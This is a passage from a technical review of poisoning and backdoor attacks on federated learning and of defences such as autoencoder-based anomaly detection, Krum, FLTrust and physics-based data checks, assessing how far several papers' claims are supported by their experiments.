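### Can attackers anticipate the threshold?

Li and colleagues argued in 2020 that their VAE detector's decisions are unpredictable to attackers, because the server sets the threshold only after every client has sent its update. They therefore considered known evasion strategies inapplicable and did not test any.

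The threshold is fairly predictable because it is the mean error of 100 clients, although attackers cannot know its exact value in advance. If honest errors average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, their mean typically varies by only about 0.05 from round to round. An update whose error is well below 1 will almost always pass. An update with no error, like $(5,0,0)$ in the example, passes whatever the mean is.

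It matters more whether attackers can predict their own reconstruction errors. They do not have the server's VAE or know which parameters it samples. But they may know a good deal about honest updates, because malicious clients with real data can train on it as instructed and see the updates that result. In a direction where honest updates have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $m$ such updates typically differs from the true honest average by about $\sigma/\sqrt m$. With 25 clients, that is a fifth of the typical difference between one client's update and the average.

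Non-IID data makes this estimate harder for a small group of attackers, whose data may not be representative. In Li and colleagues' MNIST tests, most clients had images of two digits each. Three such clients would together have about five of the ten digits on average, while 20 would have 9.9. The tests used at least 20 attackers, enough to learn about nearly every kind of honest client.

Li and colleagues also assumed that attackers see only an outdated copy of the global model. But in ordinary federated averaging, the server sends the current model to every client it selects. Attackers may also be able to obtain the public dataset from which the VAE's reference comes. That leaves mainly the choice of sampled parameters and the randomness in the VAE's training as things attackers don't know. How much protection these provide is unknown, because the 2020 experiments included no attacker who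 tried to predict the VAE's reconstruction error.

### Small shifts over many rounds

Li and colleagues' second claim was that an update small enough to pass as honest does little harm. They based it on their theorem for linear regression, which describes the effect of one round of training.

Even in a single round, the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. In simulations by Li and colleagues, sign flipping damaged the model more than random noise did when attackers had the same share of the weight, although flipping an update's sign does not change its length. Their theorem concerns the expected shift, which is zero for independent noise that averages to zero, however large, but not for a small push in a consistent direction. Reconstruction error can nevertheless be higher for the noise, because an autoencoder cannot compress scattered noise but may have learned the direction of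 the push.

The difference grows over repeated rounds. Suppose each round includes 90 honest clients, with the same spread as the four in the example, and ten attackers at 2. The attackers shift the average by 0.2. The random selection of honest clients typically moves it by about 0.15, so the attack would be hard to notice in any one round. Over 25 rounds, the random movements partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.75, while the attackers' shifts add up to 5 if nothing pulls the model back.

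Honest training often pulls the model back. In the earlier one-parameter model, suppose attackers have a tenth of the weight and push by 0.5 each round. If honest clients correct a tenth of the damage each round, it levels off at 0.5. Without any correction, it grows by 0.05 per round and reaches 10 after 200 rounds.

The recovery that Tolpegin and colleagues observed suggests that label flipping is closer to the first case. A backdoor may be closer to the second, because honest clients have no examples with the trigger. The small-harm argument is therefore reasonable for attacks on overall accuracy but weak for backdoors.

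A record of each client's updates could help the server notice when a client repeatedly pushes the model in much the same direction. But an honest client with unusual data does this too, so the record alone would not distinguish it from an attacker.

### Free riders: attackers who know only the global model

The earliest direct evidence comes from a study of free riders, clients that have no data but send fake updates to collect a reward or get the finished model. They want to avoid work rather than damage the model. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) tested one free rider among 100 clients on MNIST, using a two-layer network with about 200,000 parameters. The server trained an autoencoder on all the updates, including the fake one.

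When the free rider sent very small random numbers, its update had the lowest reconstruction error of all 100 clients. Lin and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder could easily memorise this update because its entries varied so little. The update's small size could also explain much of the result. Its entries were about a tenth as large as those of a typical honest update late in training, so even an autoencoder that always output zeros would have a squared error about 100 times lower for the free rider.

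This shows that a client can have a low error without training honestly, but it is not evidence that a harmful update can pass. If one client in 100 sends almost nothing, each training step becomes only about 1% shorter, which fits the claim that small updates do little harm.

Lin and colleagues turned to DAGMM (deep autoencoding Gaussian mixture model). It combines an update's compressed code with two measures of how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the update, estimates how common that combination is, and treats rare combinations as suspicious. DAGMM caught the random updates with both IID and non-IID data, even when the entries of the random updates varied as much as those of honest updates.

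A density estimate of this kind can also detect attacks inside the learned region, because an unusual code can have a low density even when the reconstruction is perfect. The honest codes in the worked example have a standard deviation of 1.58, so the attacker at 5 lies 3.2 standard deviations from their mean. But if the server fits the density to all five clients, the attacker shifts the mean toward itself and widens the spread, and so lies only 1.6 standard deviations away. Lin and colleagues trained DAGMM on all the received updates, so a large enough group of attackers could mask themselves in the same way.

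Free riders that imitated honest updates were harder to catch. They knew only the global models the server had sent them. DAGMM missed one type of imitation early in training when the server used a low learning rate, and it missed a more careful type both early and late. Lin and colleagues added the standard deviation of each update's entries as another input, and DAGMM then caught a single free rider in all these cases. When 20 of the 100 clients were free riders, no threshold completely separated them from the honest clients, with or without the extra input.

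Both detectors caught all 20 free riders when each client took part in only some rounds. They then had older information, and their updates varied much more than honest ones. This suggests that a server can make imitation harder by limiting how often each client sees the global model.

The study used only MNIST and one small network, and it describes testing the plain autoencoder only on the small random fake updates. It therefore provides little evidence on how well reconstruction error alone would detect a realistic imitation.

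### Attackers who see other clients' updates

*Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) and *Graph Representation-Based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describe attacks that use graph autoencoders to produce harmful updates resembling honest ones the attacker has overheard. Both attacks are designed to pass distance or similarity checks, not reconstruction-error detectors.

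In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's defence, all its settings and every honest update in the round before it sends its own. Few real attackers would know this much. The paper uses this worst case because a defence that holds here should also hold against weaker attackers. A defence that fails this test might still stop an attacker who knows less.

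Researchers designed backdoor attacks against 13 defences and tested them against seven, with 20 clients training an image network on CIFAR-10. A single malicious client defeated a limit on the length of updates. Its backdoor worked 90.5% of the time, while the model's accuracy on clean images was 87.9%. This is strong evidence against relying on length alone, and shows that an update small enough to pass a filter can do serious harm.

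None of the seven defences uses PCA or reconstruction error. BART-FL, which clusters updates after PCA, is the closest of the 13. Fenaux and colleagues described attacks on BART-FL and three other outlier detectors but left testing the attacks to future work. They expect them to work as well as the attacks they ran against two similar detectors.

An attacker's update could plausibly pass as honest, because PCA has no secret settings and an attacker who knows every update can calculate the same components as the server. It is still unknown how often this would succeed against BART-FL, or how much the success rate would fall if the attacker had to estimate the honest updates.

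### Honest training on false data

Some attackers don't need to disguise their updates. In plain data poisoning, such as label flipping, a client follows the training procedure but uses false data, and it needs no knowledge of the detector.

Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, tested detection by reconstruction error on water plants that train a shared model to detect intrusions. The shared model is also an autoencoder, but it reconstructs sensor readings instead of client updates, and it raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. Attackers can make it miss a particular intrusion by presenting readings from that intrusion as normal training data.

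For the main experiments, Nijsse and colleagues divided a small water treatment plant's record of normal operation into ten periods and gave one to each of ten clients, three of which were malicious. The researchers tested four kinds of false data with seven ways of combining updates, and measured how many of the targeted intrusion readings the final model still detected.

| Method | Poisoned updates accepted | Targeted recall lost (percentage points) |
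|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| Median of each parameter | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Limit on update length | 100% | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| FoolsGold, two of the four attacks | 82% and 100% | 4.0 and 6.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| FLTrust | 8% to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Krum | 0% | 9.2 |

The trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each parameter. FLTrust compares every update with one that the server computes from clean data. Krum uses only the update that lies closest to its neighbours.

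Nijsse and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that an update trained on fabricated readings is indistinguishable from an honest one. Plain averaging accepts every update by design, and the length limit only shortens updates, so the 100% acceptance rates for these two methods are not evidence that the poisoned updates looked normal. Krum never chose a malicious client. Picking one of the ten clients at random each round would avoid all three attackers for 25 rounds only about once in 7,500 runs, so the poisoned updates differed from the honest ones in ways that some methods could detect. Krum lost recall because it used only one client's update each round, not because of poisoning.

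The experiments did not include a PCA or reconstruction-error check on the updates, so they do not show whether one would have caught the attackers. In a larger set of 20 runs with plain averaging, replaying recorded intrusions as normal data lowered targeted recall from 19.8% to 13.3%, but the model's overall F1 stayed at about 0.77, so such damage can easily go unnoticed.

### Checking the data instead of the update

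Nijsse and colleagues propose that clients prove their data obeys the laws of physics. The water level in a tank, for example, should change in line with the measured flow in and out. The server learns these rules from clean records and rejects a client if more than 1% of its readings break them. A cryptographic proof, which took 12 seconds to produce on a laptop, lets the client show that it passes without revealing the readings.

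Across three datasets, this check rejected none of the 25 honest clients' data. Nijsse and colleagues also tested it against an adaptive attacker who knew all the rules and tolerances and adjusted the replayed intrusions to satisfy them. With nine rules, the server accepted 38 of 60 malicious batches. But the adjustments distorted the data and made the poison less effective. Across five of the aggregation methods, the adjustments alone prevented 55% of the recall loss, and adding the check raised this to 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%).

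The result depends heavily on which rules the server uses. With only five rules, the check added no significant protection beyond the effect of the adjustments. Nijsse and colleagues introduced the larger set after the smaller one missed a ten-hour intrusion, so the 78% may be somewhat optimistic for a new plant.

The check also cannot confirm that a client trained on the data it presented, so a client could prove that one dataset is valid and then train on another. It accepts every attack that uses honest data and changes only the update, so the server would still need a filter for those attacks. Most federated learning tasks, such as training on a phone's text messages, have no physical laws to check the data against.

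### How the defenders reply

*FedNIA* argues that poisoned updates that evade its detector have limited effect because most accepted updates are honest, but it does not test this against an attacker designed to evade the detector. An honest majority does limit the shift in any one round, but the length-limit experiment of Fenaux and colleagues, in which 19 of the 20 clients were honest, shows that this may not stop a backdoor.

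Wan and colleagues respond by repairing suspicious updates instead of rejecting them. This helped slightly against the "little is enough" attack, but that attack was not tailored to their autoencoder. LayerCAM-AE caught attackers who stayed close to the global model, though those attackers were not trying to produce normal heat maps.

Fenaux and colleagues tested their defence against an adaptive attacker. The defence combines a filter with extra training meant to remove any backdoor that gets through. After combining each round's updates, the server trains the global model further on a small clean dataset. The filter should stop large changes, and the extra training should undo small ones. An attack can then succeed only if its change is small enough to pass the filter but too large for the extra training to remove.

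Fenaux and colleagues tried this with up to eight malicious clients among 20. They appear to count a defence as broken when the backdoor works more than half the time. Multi-Metrics scores clients on three measures of distance and similarity, and median of means takes the median of several group averages.

| First defence | Attackers needed to break it alone | Attackers needed with extra training | Backdoor success with extra training |
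|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% |
| Length limit | 1 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94.3% |

Three combinations of defences withstood attack, and did so again in tests on MNIST and on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. The extra training made little difference to the two versions of median of means, so adding a second defence does not always help.

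Even the successful combinations did not remove the backdoor completely. With Multi-Metrics, the backdoor still worked on more than a third of the triggered images. Accuracy also fell. With eight attackers, it was 80.1% for FLAME alone and 74.9% for the combination with extra training.

Fenaux and colleagues tested the combinations of a filter and extra training with attacks designed for the filter. They argue that the best attack on the filter must also be the best attack on the combination, because both require the largest change that the filter accepts. This holds only if their attacks on the filters were the best possible and if the size of a change determines how hard it is to remove. A different attack might find a change of the same size that survives the extra training better.

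The extra training used 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the training set and slightly fewer than the average client had. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the images could come from public data, a trusted client or users who agree to share theirs. A server with such a dataset could also use it to produce clean reference updates for training a VAE, but no experiment has combined this extra training with a reconstruction-error detector as the first defence.
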